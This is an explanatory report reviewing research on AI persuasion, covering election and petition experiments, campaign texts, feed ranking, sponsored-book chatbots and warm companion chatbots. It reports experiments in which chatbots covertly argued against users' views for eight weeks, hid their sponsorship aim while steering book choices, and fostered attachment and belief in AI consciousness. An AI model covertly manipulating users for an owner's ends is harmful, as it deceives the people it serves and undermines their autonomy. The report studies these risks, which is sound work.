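None of the election experiments checked how people actually voted. About one person in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed their answer about how they would vote if the election were held that day. Rand cautioned that voting intentions are not actual votes. Ballots are secret, but researchers could at least use public records of who voted to test whether a chatbot affects turnout, as the 2010 Facebook experiment did for its message encouraging people to vote.

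Persuasion should become harder as the stakes rise. As in the model of the prosecutor and the judge, a persuader can gain little from listeners who need to be nearly certain before they act. This may partly explain why the conversations affected clicking so much less than signing.

But a persuader with plenty of time could break a large request into small steps. The petition conversations in which models led people from small commitments to larger ones lasted only about seven minutes, and the goal was only a signature. Nobody has measured how far the same approach could take a person over several months. Researchers can't ethically have an AI try to talk people into giving up their savings or harming themselves, so evidence about the most dangerous acts will have to come mainly from real cases.

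## Will people listen to AI outside experiments?

Most people ignore invitations to talk politics with an AI. In two American cases, one using online ads and the other campaign texts, about 1.2% of the people reached started a conversation. A chatbot that people already use doesn't need to invite them, but it may get few chances to discuss politics. In an eight-week experiment, a chatbot that argued covertly whenever a policy came up barely changed its users' opinions of that policy.

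### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Joshua Kalla, a Yale political scientist who also worked on the studies by Chen and colleagues, ran the experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without the secret instructions. The third also used the ordinary version, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

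Eight weeks of covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's attitudes are spread. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the open conversation would move someone in the middle of the population past about 14% of other people, and the covert arguments would move them past about 1%. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 21 percentage points for the open conversation and 1 percentage point for the covert arguments.

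An effect of 0.034 standard deviations could be due to chance. If the three groups were equally large, random differences between any two of them would typically be about 0.04 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's starting opinions. The covert arguments may therefore have had no effect, or perhaps twice the measured effect. But chance can't explain the gap between the covert and open methods. Stubbornness can't explain it either, because random assignment made the groups alike and the open conversation changed many people's minds.

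Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. In the experiment, that conversation had a large effect compared with earlier work, such as the increases of 13 to 20 percentage points that Chen and colleagues found for a different policy. Eight weeks of ordinary use may have strengthened the effect by making people trust the chatbot more, but this is untested because nobody had the open conversation without those eight weeks.

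### Few chances or weak arguments?

The covert chatbot may have had little effect because the policy rarely came up, because its arguments were weak when it did, or because people had forgotten the early ones by the end. If 40% of an effect remains after a month, as in the British experiments of 2025, arguments spread evenly over eight weeks would have kept about half of their effect by the end, on average. The open conversation came last, so its effect presumably had little time to fade.

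| Strength of one covert argument, compared with the open conversation | Encounters per user that would explain the result, without fading | With fading |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| Half | 0.19 | 0.4 |
| One tenth | 0.9 | 2 |

So if a covert argument worked as well as an open one, only one user in five or ten could have encountered it. If it was a tenth as effective, the average user could have encountered it once or twice.

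People don't seem to talk to chatbots about politics much. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question. The 8% comes from a Pew survey in October 2026, at the height of a campaign. A single economic policy should come up less often than elections in general, although it might also arise through somebody's work or studies. Most users probably wouldn't mention it in any given eight weeks.

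Secrecy alone probably doesn't weaken an AI's arguments. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, an AI that just supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points. When people were told that the AI would try to persuade them, belief fell by 9.1 points. Neither result differed clearly from the standard version's. The models that collected signatures for British petitions also hid their purpose and did well.

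But the participants in those studies had come to discuss the subject, whereas a covert persuader usually has to fit its case into an answer about something else. Even the shortened conversations in the conspiracy study contained 588 words from the AI and about 18 factual claims, and the AI in the comparison with expert persuaders made about 37. Someone who asks for help with a household budget might accept one sentence about tax policy, but would probably notice 18 claims about it. Kalla's result therefore probably reflects both few chances to raise the subject and arguments with little content. Few chances could explain the result alone, but the arguments would need to have had very little content to explain it without them.

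### What a less patient chatbot might do

Kalla's chatbot discussed the policy only when users brought it up. A chatbot that raised the subject itself would have far more chances to influence them. Suppose it did so once a week with every user, each attempt had a tenth of the effect of an open conversation, and the effects added up while fading at the rate assumed above. After eight weeks, attitudes would have moved by about 0.14 standard deviations, four times as much as in the experiment. Only another experiment could show whether this would happen, or whether users would get annoyed and leave, or realise what the chatbot was doing and discount everything it told them.

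The experiment also covered only one policy. A company could slant its chatbot's answers on fifty subjects at once, which would give it a chance to influence users on whichever one they raised. Participants also had no long history with the chatbot, unlike someone who has relied on the same assistant for years. The owner of a widely used product can also steer people without making an argument.

Even an effect of 1 percentage point could matter to such an owner. In a country with 30 million voters, if half use the chatbot and half of those users oppose the owner's position, 1% of those opponents is 75,000 people. That is half of the about 150,000 voters who would have to switch sides to reverse a one-point election result. However, usually far fewer people change their vote than change their view on a policy.

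### Exposure varies more than skill

Ben Tappin, one of the researchers behind the British experiments, thinks that research on persuasion has concentrated too much on how persuasive messages are and too little on how many people see them. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, he argues that the effect of online content depends on both, but that audience size varies far more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely even ten times as persuasive as average ones.

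A video that persuades three in every thousand viewers will persuade 150 people if 50,000 watch it, while a video a third as persuasive will persuade 5,000 if five million watch it.

Older research on advertising supports the claim that persuasiveness varies little. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The average effect on how people planned to vote was less than one percentage point. The effect hardly depended on whether an ad attacked or praised a candidate, who had paid for it, which party the viewer supported or how close the election was.

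AI conversations are a harder case for Tappin because they can be much more persuasive than ads. The gains of 5 to 7 points in the Canadian election experiment are perhaps five to ten times what an ad achieves. But almost everyone shown an unskippable ad is exposed to it, while only about one person in 80 accepts an invitation to talk. If a campaign switched from ads to conversations, the loss of audience would outweigh even a tenfold increase in its effect on each person.

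But his argument has a gap, because exposure can vary a lot without a persuader being able to increase it. Most videos that reach millions do so partly by luck, and attempts to repeat the success usually fail. A campaign that can't enlarge its audience gains more from better arguments, even if exposure explains most of the difference between it and its rivals. Persuasive skill may also increase exposure, for instance when people share a conversation that impressed them.

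Researchers who find large effects in experiments tend to accept that people may not listen to AI outside them. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand said that chatbots persuade people only if those people engage with them, and he called this a high bar. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) likewise argues that most studies enforce exposure and so don't measure whether people accept being contacted by a campaign's AI at all.

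### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate what it would cost to persuade people with a chatbot outside an experiment. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a video each raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately. After a month, each increase was about 5 points, which they used as the lasting effect. They then found out what it costs to get somebody to talk to a chatbot.

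Researchers spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to have a conversation with an AI, and 55 people typed at least one message. With 5 cents added for running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If one conversation in twenty produces a lasting change, each persuaded voter costs about $74. They also ran a second set of ads that offered people $1 to take part, and hired people through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants.

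| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through unpaid Meta ads | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| YouTube ads that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

For the last row, Chen's team assumed that an ad has only 1% of the effect outside an experiment that it has inside one. This was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign professionals they asked, whose answers ranged up to 60%, with a median of 14%. For the chatbot, the team assumed that the whole effect would carry over.

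The result depends on these assumptions. With the experts' median of 14%, an ad would persuade voters for about $7 each, a small fraction of the chatbot's price. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14%, its price would rise to between $340 and $530. Some shrinkage is likely, because the transcripts showed that people recruited through Meta were less engaged or less persuadable than the paid participants. So despite the finding that AI is somewhat cheaper than ordinary campaigning, it could easily be more expensive.

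The team had good reason to be harsh on advertising. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on phone calls, home visits, mailings and ads. Their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Early contact sometimes seemed to work when researchers measured it straight away, but the effect had gone by election day. Professionals also tend to overestimate how persuasive their messages are. If the true effect of an ad is zero, ads can't win votes at any price, so a figure of $100 per vote overstates how well they work.

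If newer models' lasting effect grew in proportion to the immediate rise of 20 points that Chen and colleagues found in 2026, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third, to between $31 and $48. But better models would not lower the cost of the ads and payments needed to start each conversation, which made up nearly all of the total.

Reaching enough people was a separate problem. YouTube estimated that a month of ads could reach 42 million viewers. At the assumed effect, that would yield 21,000 extra votes, and a campaign could buy another month. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would yield 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the $1 offer in the Meta ad, 102 (1.2%) typed something and 73 typed at least twice.

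At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. That is more than the 21,000 votes from YouTube, which doesn't fit well with the team's view that ordinary methods are easier to scale. But the campaign would have to show the ad to half the country's adults, and people may respond less to a politician than to the university that ran these ads. Those who ignored the offer of a dollar the first time are also unlikely to respond to a second invitation.

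### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns tried something similar before the congressional elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters despite describing himself as "personally pretty against AI". He wanted people to feel that the campaign was listening to them. The chatbots work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

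One firm sent 3 million texts, which led to about 35,000 conversations, a rate of 1.2%. The Meta ad that offered a dollar had the same rate, probably by coincidence.

Multiplying the five factors gives a rough estimate of what those texts could have achieved if every conversation had been an attempt at persuasion. In the table, the estimate for a ballot measure that people haven't thought much about is based on the effects that Chen's team found for college tuition. The estimate for a choice between famous candidates is based on the rise of about 2 points in support for Kamala Harris in the 2024 experiment, and on the assumption that 40% of this rise lasts a month. Both estimates are also based on the assumption that half of the people with a lasting change go on to vote.

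| Factor | Unfamiliar ballot measure | Famous candidates |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| People who attend (1.2%) | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| People who change their mind (13% or 2%) | 4,550 | 700 |
| People whose change lasts a month | 1,750 | 280 |
| People who vote accordingly | 875 | 140 |

Most candidates for Congress are less familiar than a presidential nominee, so the real figure for a typical race might fall between the two columns. It might also be lower than both, because people who reply to a political text probably follow politics more closely and hold firmer opinions than those who don't. Some of the 35,000 conversations must also have been very short, since more than a quarter of the people who answered the paid Meta ad stopped after one message. The texts were presumably also spread over many races.

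Attention has more room to grow than any other factor in this example. If everyone who got a text had replied, the totals would be 86 times as large. If everyone who did reply had changed their mind, the totals would be about 8 times as large for the ballot measure and about 50 times as large for the famous candidates.

The number of phones in a country limits how much sending more texts can help. Texting all 60 million people in a country, at the same rates, would start about 700,000 conversations, and 35,000 people would still have changed minds a month later. If half of those people voted, they could reverse a lead of about a tenth of a percentage point among 30 million voters. A shift that small would rarely matter outside a very close referendum.

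Some voters were asking chatbots for election advice on their own. *دراسة أميركية*, a report in the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, describes a Yale study that followed about 2,500 weekly chatbot users in 35 states during October 2026. Of these users, 36% asked a chatbot for help choosing a candidate. They were taking part in a study of election questions, so the share in everyday life must be much smaller. Once users had described their views, ChatGPT suggested a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

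By contrast, when CITP had 160 people put set questions to their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days of the campaign, only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. The chatbots seem willing to match voters with candidates, but reluctant to pick one unprompted. The companies that run the chatbots have free access to people who ask whom to vote for, an audience a campaign would pay a great deal to reach.

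### Why nobody has seen a large effect

In the LessWrong essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI can out-persuade expert humans and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, its effects should be visible by now. He finds no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world. He accepts the experimental results, including those on elections and charity donations, but thinks they have not carried over to ordinary life.

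The midterms seem to support his view. Spending to promote AI-generated ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, most of it on behalf of Republicans, but the Democrats won easily. *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, notes that James Talarico won in Texas after his opponent's campaign released an AI video of him defacing a Bible with a crayon. Many of the ads were too absurd to believe, and voters may have found them manipulative. Foreign operations had trouble finding an audience. Three networks of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from within their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, said that an operation's first challenge is reaching people, and thought that most small operations fail to do so.

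Election results are a poor way to detect such effects. A landslide would hide an effect of one percentage point, and nobody knows how Talarico would have done without the video. The ads also differ from what the experiments tested, because a fake video can't answer a voter's questions. Political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that some foreign operations may have gone unnoticed or been quietly stopped, and that people who were targeted have reasons not to talk about it.

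The record of ordinary campaigning further weakens Tadepalli's argument. If human campaigners have almost no effect on average in general elections, an AI could be several times as persuasive without visibly changing the results. AI has also had little time to affect elections. The study that compared AI with debaters and canvassers came out in June 2026, and campaigns were still experimenting with AI texts five months later. Covert or small-scale uses, such as fraud against a few wealthy people, wouldn't show up in election results.

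These replies explain why large effects could be hard to see, but they do not show that such effects exist. Somebody who believed in superpersuasion a few years ago might well have expected at least one clear case by late 2026, such as a campaign that won unexpectedly and credited its chatbots. The lack of such a case is some evidence against the view that persuasive skill alone overcomes every obstacle. It is much weaker evidence against the view that controlling a popular assistant brings influence, because no owner is known to have tried to swing an election that way.

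Persuasion is a "fuzzy" task, meaning its results are hard to check, and Tadepalli treats AI's failure to persuade people outside the laboratory as a sign of whether its progress will extend to other fuzzy tasks, such as research. Kalla's experiment suggests instead that the skill survived outside a brief survey, since after eight weeks of ordinary use, one open conversation still moved people by 21 points. A comparable group used the covert chatbot for just as long, but they probably had little reason to talk about the policy.

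## How far can feeds, assistants and companions steer people?

Products that people already use can redirect many small choices. In one experiment, a shopping chatbot told to promote certain books nearly tripled the share of people who picked them. Social media feeds have modestly shifted some political opinions without changing party loyalty. People who used a friendly chatbot for a month became more attached to it but no happier. So far, these products have been better at increasing their own use than at changing firmly held beliefs.

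### Audiences that need no invitation

Only about 1.2% of the people who got a campaign's AI text messages replied, but Google's AI products already have a large audience. By June 2026, more than 2.5 billion people a month, about 30% of the world's population, saw AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, according to The New Indian Express. AI Mode, a version of search that works like a chatbot, had more than a billion monthly users. The Gemini app passed a billion in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, as Rijo reports. ChatGPT was still ahead in the United States, where it received about half of all prompts to seven leading assistants in June, against 30% for Gemini.

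Monthly figures overstate how committed these audiences are, because they count people who see only one summary in a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses the stricter measure of weekly use and puts the number of people using leading AI systems at 700 million or more. But even if one slanted summary changed what only one in a thousand AI Overviews users did, it would affect 2.5 million people.

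Social media has a larger audience, over 5 billion people, and takes up far more of their time. Researchers have also studied it for much longer, so feeds are a good place to look for evidence of how far a channel's owner can steer people.

### How a feed learns to hold attention

The ranking system behind a social media feed learns from records of what people did with earlier posts, such as liking them, replying or watching to the end. For each new post, it estimates how likely the user is to react in each of these ways, and adds the estimates up:

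score of a post = sum of (value of a reaction × estimated chance of that reaction)

Suppose a site values a like at 1 point and a reply at 10. If a user has a 4% chance of liking a news report and a 0.2% chance of replying to it, the report scores 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. An insulting post with a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23, so it ranks above the report, even though the user is less likely to like it. If the user sends an angry reply, the system learns from it and ranks similar posts higher next time. This can happen even if nobody wants an angry feed, but the site's owner sets the point values and could also add points based on a post's politics.

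In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that hundreds of users would see in each feed.

| Posts in the feed | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
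| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Ranked posts had nearly five times as many likes, partly because the system favours posts that people like and partly because it shows those posts to more people. The biggest change in content was that posts from news organisations fell by more than half. The shift towards conservative posts was small by comparison.

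### Switching the ranking off and on

Around the 2020 US presidential election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Andrew Guess and colleagues, 2023) found that these users spent much less time on the sites. According to the researchers' announcement, published on Scimex as *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, people who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent only 37% more. Switching to the chronological feed therefore cut their time by about a fifth.

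The change also raised political content in their Facebook feeds by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, and it cut uncivil posts by 43%. But people's political attitudes, knowledge and feelings towards the other party did not measurably change. The experiment was large enough to detect a very small change in those feelings, of about 0.03 standard deviations.

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on X without the company's help. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Like Guess and colleagues, they found no significant effect on attitudes when people gave up the ranked feed. But people who had been using the chronological feed and switched to the ranked one became more conservative on several questions:

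- The share who thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%.
- The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33.4% to 40.9%.
- Across all the questions on policy and current events, opinions moved by 0.12 standard deviations.

In Kalla's experiment, one openly persuasive conversation had about three times this effect, and eight weeks with his covert chatbot had less than a third of it. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but nobody using X had to agree to a political conversation.

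Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching the ranking on has an effect, while switching it off has none, because people start following accounts they discover in the ranked feed. After seven weeks with the ranking on, more of them followed conservative activists. Even their chronological feeds would by then have contained about 9 percentage points more conservative posts, although the ranking itself had added only about 3. People still follow those accounts after the ranking is switched off, so anyone who has used it for years keeps much of its effect. If this is right, the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram came too late to detect the ranking's influence.

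The design can't confirm this explanation. Only about a quarter of users had chosen the chronological feed beforehand, and they may be easier to influence in ways the researchers didn't measure. Adjusting for age, education and other known differences didn't change the result. The estimated effect of switching on the algorithmic feed comes from only about 1,200 people, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations.

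The amount of political content and the kind of opinion measured could also help explain the different results. Politics made up about half of the posts on X, but only 13.5% on Facebook and 5.3% on Instagram. Neither study changed people's feelings towards the parties, and Gauthier's team found no change in party loyalty either, so the two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Opinions about Zelensky or a court case are probably less fixed than those attitudes. Tech Policy Press notes that stable attitudes generally don't shift in surveys after short-term changes to a product.

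### Steering a feed on purpose

Changing the order of posts can affect how people feel about the other party if it targets the right posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 election campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts in each person's feed that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts. For one week, the extension moved these posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

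People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that Americans' feelings towards the other party took about three years to change by that much. Both effects are barely statistically significant, and they were measured only a day after the experiment, so they may not have lasted. Changes in anger and sadness had already disappeared by then.

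For an owner who wanted to steer people, the most useful finding may be that about three quarters of participants reported no effect on their experience of X, and no measure of use clearly changed. The hostile posts made up only about a tenth of what people saw, or around 17 posts a day, so there was still plenty to read without them. This suggests an owner can steer a feed a little without driving users away. Steering it a lot might make more of them leave, because the feed would have to omit more of what they came for.

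### Time that people would rather not spend

Many people spend more time on feeds than they want to. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults who let an app record their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers paid some of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Over three weeks, their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less than a control group, so part of their earlier use was probably habit.

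Other participants could set daily limits that blocked an app once they had used up their time. The limits were optional, but 89% used them, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they could stop whenever they wanted to.

From these results and an economic model, Allcott's team estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes less a day, a 31% reduction, if they had no problems with self-control. Those 48 minutes are three times as long as the average American spends reading. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2022), adds that people are partly unaware of these problems.

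The true figure today could be higher or lower. The experiment took place early in the pandemic and before short videos spread to every major app. Its participants volunteered, and the researchers helped them choose their limits, which probably made the limits more effective. But if the estimate is roughly right, people would have chosen to spend more than two thirds of the time anyway.

Product design can therefore increase the share of attention that a company gets, but when people watch videos for an extra 48 minutes, the company doesn't get to spend all that time persuading them. A ranking system trained to hold attention fills the time with whatever keeps people watching, which on X was mostly entertainment. Each political post that people would rather skip reduces the attention the owner gets.

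### Following an assistant's advice

People ask assistants for advice, and often report taking it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied 2,302 British adults. Among those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. The rate was still 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. The study found that following the advice did not improve participants' well-being.

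Those figures probably overstate how far the AI changed what people did. They come from people's own reports, and some people would have done the same thing without any advice. Assistants also tend to agree with their users. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which several models gave more flattering and agreeable advice than people did. If an assistant tells somebody who wants to leave a job that leaving sounds sensible, and they leave, the AI may have made little difference. People also don't follow AI advice blindly. In an experiment cited in *Tailored to you*, few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

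To measure influence properly, researchers have to decide at random what the AI recommends. In a similar experiment in 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Writing assistants may influence people effectively because the argument appears as the user's own words.

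### Sponsored books

Shopping provides the clearest evidence that an assistant can steer people towards something its owner has chosen. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers had randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so random choices would land on a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked with a chatbot built on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

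Afterwards, participants could name the books they thought the system had promoted. The last column shows the average share of those books that were sponsored, counting people who noticed no promotion as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
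| Chatbot persuading people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, but hiding its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The openly persuasive chatbot led about half of the people who would have picked an unsponsored book on the search page to pick a sponsored one instead. The labels and warning made no significant difference. Hiding the chatbot's aim made the persuasion harder to detect but cut its effect by about half, which is a drawback for an owner who fears discovery.

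Most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote about the sponsored books. Putting them first did very little, whether on a search page or in a chat. This complicates the view that control of the channel matters more than argument. The channel still mattered, because people had turned to the chatbot for help and so were ready to read its case, but controlling it would have achieved almost nothing without an argument.

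The stakes were also very low. When offered a choice between the book and $1, about two thirds of participants took the dollar. Those in the persuasive conditions kept their books about as often as everyone else. After learning which books were sponsored, about one in seven of those who had kept them changed their minds.

The hypothetical assistant described earlier answered 50 million shopping questions a day and changed 2% of purchases. If its effect were as large as that of the chatbot that hid its aim, it would change 18%, or about 9 million purchases a day. A real advertiser would probably achieve much less. In the experiment, a fifth of the catalogue was sponsored, so the chatbot could usually find a sponsored book that suited the reader, whereas a company that sells one brand of kettle can offer only that kettle. Shoppers spending their own money would also pay more attention to the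 price.

### Defaults, and how effects shrink

Governments' experience with nudges, which are small changes such as a reminder or a simpler letter, is a reason to be cautious about impressive experiments on steering people. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compared 26 trials from academic papers with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two American government "nudge units". In the academic trials, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the researchers wanted from 26.0% to 34.7%. In the government trials, it raised the share from 17.2% to 18.6%.

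Selective publication explains about 70% of the difference, according to the version DellaVigna and Linos published in 2022. The typical academic trial had only 484 people in each nudged group, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 6 percentage points or more. Researchers seldom published trials that detected no effect, so the published trials were disproportionately those in which the effect was large or looked large by chance.

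The book experiment is much less open to this problem. Its groups were also small, at about 400 people each, but chance could not plausibly produce a gap of 39 percentage points. The changes of 5 to 7 points on X are closer to the size that selective publication tends to exaggerate. Both teams registered their plans in advance, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

DellaVigna and Linos left out changes to defaults, the options people get if they do nothing, and note that these tend to have larger effects. Government nudge units can seldom change a default, but the owner of an assistant can change one for every user at once. Defaults will matter more as assistants start to act for their users, and Rijo reports that Google plans to let AI agents make bookings and purchases inside Search. Someone who asks an agent to book a room near the station may never see the hotels it rejected.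 The average government nudge changes behaviour by 1.4 percentage points. If a default in such a product had the same effect on 2.5 billion users, it would change the behaviour of 35 million people.

### A month with a companion

One in three British adults had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, according to a survey in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). About 4% did so daily. In an experiment in the same paper, 2,028 people talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made some versions of the chatbot warm and others cold by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest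 in the user's life.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people who used the warm versions were on average 6 points sadder when the weekly conversations ended, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. They gained no measurable benefit to their emotional or social health.

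Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. Some people would show it by chance because such ratings vary from week to week, so comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. When emotional conversations with a warm version were compared to political conversations with a cold one, it was about one more person for every 11.

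Attachment peaked at a warmth of about 0.5 on the researchers' scale from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest). It was lower for the warmest version, perhaps because people found that version false. The typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3, so developers could still increase attachment by making their models somewhat warmer, though this appears to work only up to a point.

In a 2025 trial of 981 people by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, those who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than the other way round.

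The British trial did find a change in belief that nobody had argued for. After a month, users of the warm versions were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious, although most people still thought it wasn't. A single conversation had no such effect. Blake Lemoine's belief that Google's chatbot was sentient was an extreme case, but ordinary users' beliefs can evidently shift in the same direction.

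### From more use to chosen beliefs

The belief in conscious AI was a by-product of warmth, so it is weak evidence that an owner could instil a belief of its choosing. Attachment might still make that easier. People who discussed personal problems became more reliant on the chatbot than people who discussed politics. Reliance included wanting to take problems to the chatbot and acting on its advice. The difference grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Nobody has yet tested whether such users would also accept the chatbot's opinion on a tax or a candidate.

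An assistant can answer people's objections to a political argument, but it usually has to wait for the user to raise the subject, which probably limited the effect of Kalla's covert chatbot. A feed can show people political content every day, but it can't respond to what they think. An assistant that wrote each user a morning news briefing and then discussed it would have both advantages, and researchers could test one with existing methods.

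By a rough calculation, even a feed might change many people's views. If 10 million of a country's 30 million voters used it, and a change to its ranking moved 5% of them to a different view on some issue, that would be 500,000 people. This is almost 300 times the 1,750 or so whose minds 3 million campaign texts might have changed for a month. If one in ten of the 500,000 also switched from the leading party to its rival, the 50,000 switches would be a third of the number needed to reverse a one-point lead.

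This may be too generous, because the 5% comes from people who were new to X's ranked feed. Three quarters of users already had the ranking, so any effect on them had probably happened before. To move them further, an owner would have to change what the ranking promotes, as Piccardi and colleagues did, and keep the change in place long enough to alter which accounts they follow.

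## Do resistance and rival persuaders cancel the effect?

Resistance and rival persuaders weaken AI persuasion, but neither reliably cancels it. In two studies, a short warning before a conversation with AI cut the AI's persuasive effect by a quarter to a half, while labelling a message as AI-written made no clear difference. People who heard two AIs argue opposite sides judged factual claims better than people who heard only one. But hearing a debate protects only the people who hear both sides, and it does little against a leaning that every AI shares.

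### Warnings

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether attacks on a chatbot's neutrality make it less persuasive. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of the message added facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then had three exchanges with each participant to try to change their mind.

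On a scale from 0 to 4, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 points after the strongest warning, which reduced the AI's effect by 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. Warned participants wrote more and argued back more, rather than losing interest in the conversation.

The researchers could truthfully make Altman look like an opponent to either side because he has donated to many Democrats and also gave $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Politicians could do the same to other AI companies. The warning also made people resist good arguments, since ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists and had been told to stay truthful.

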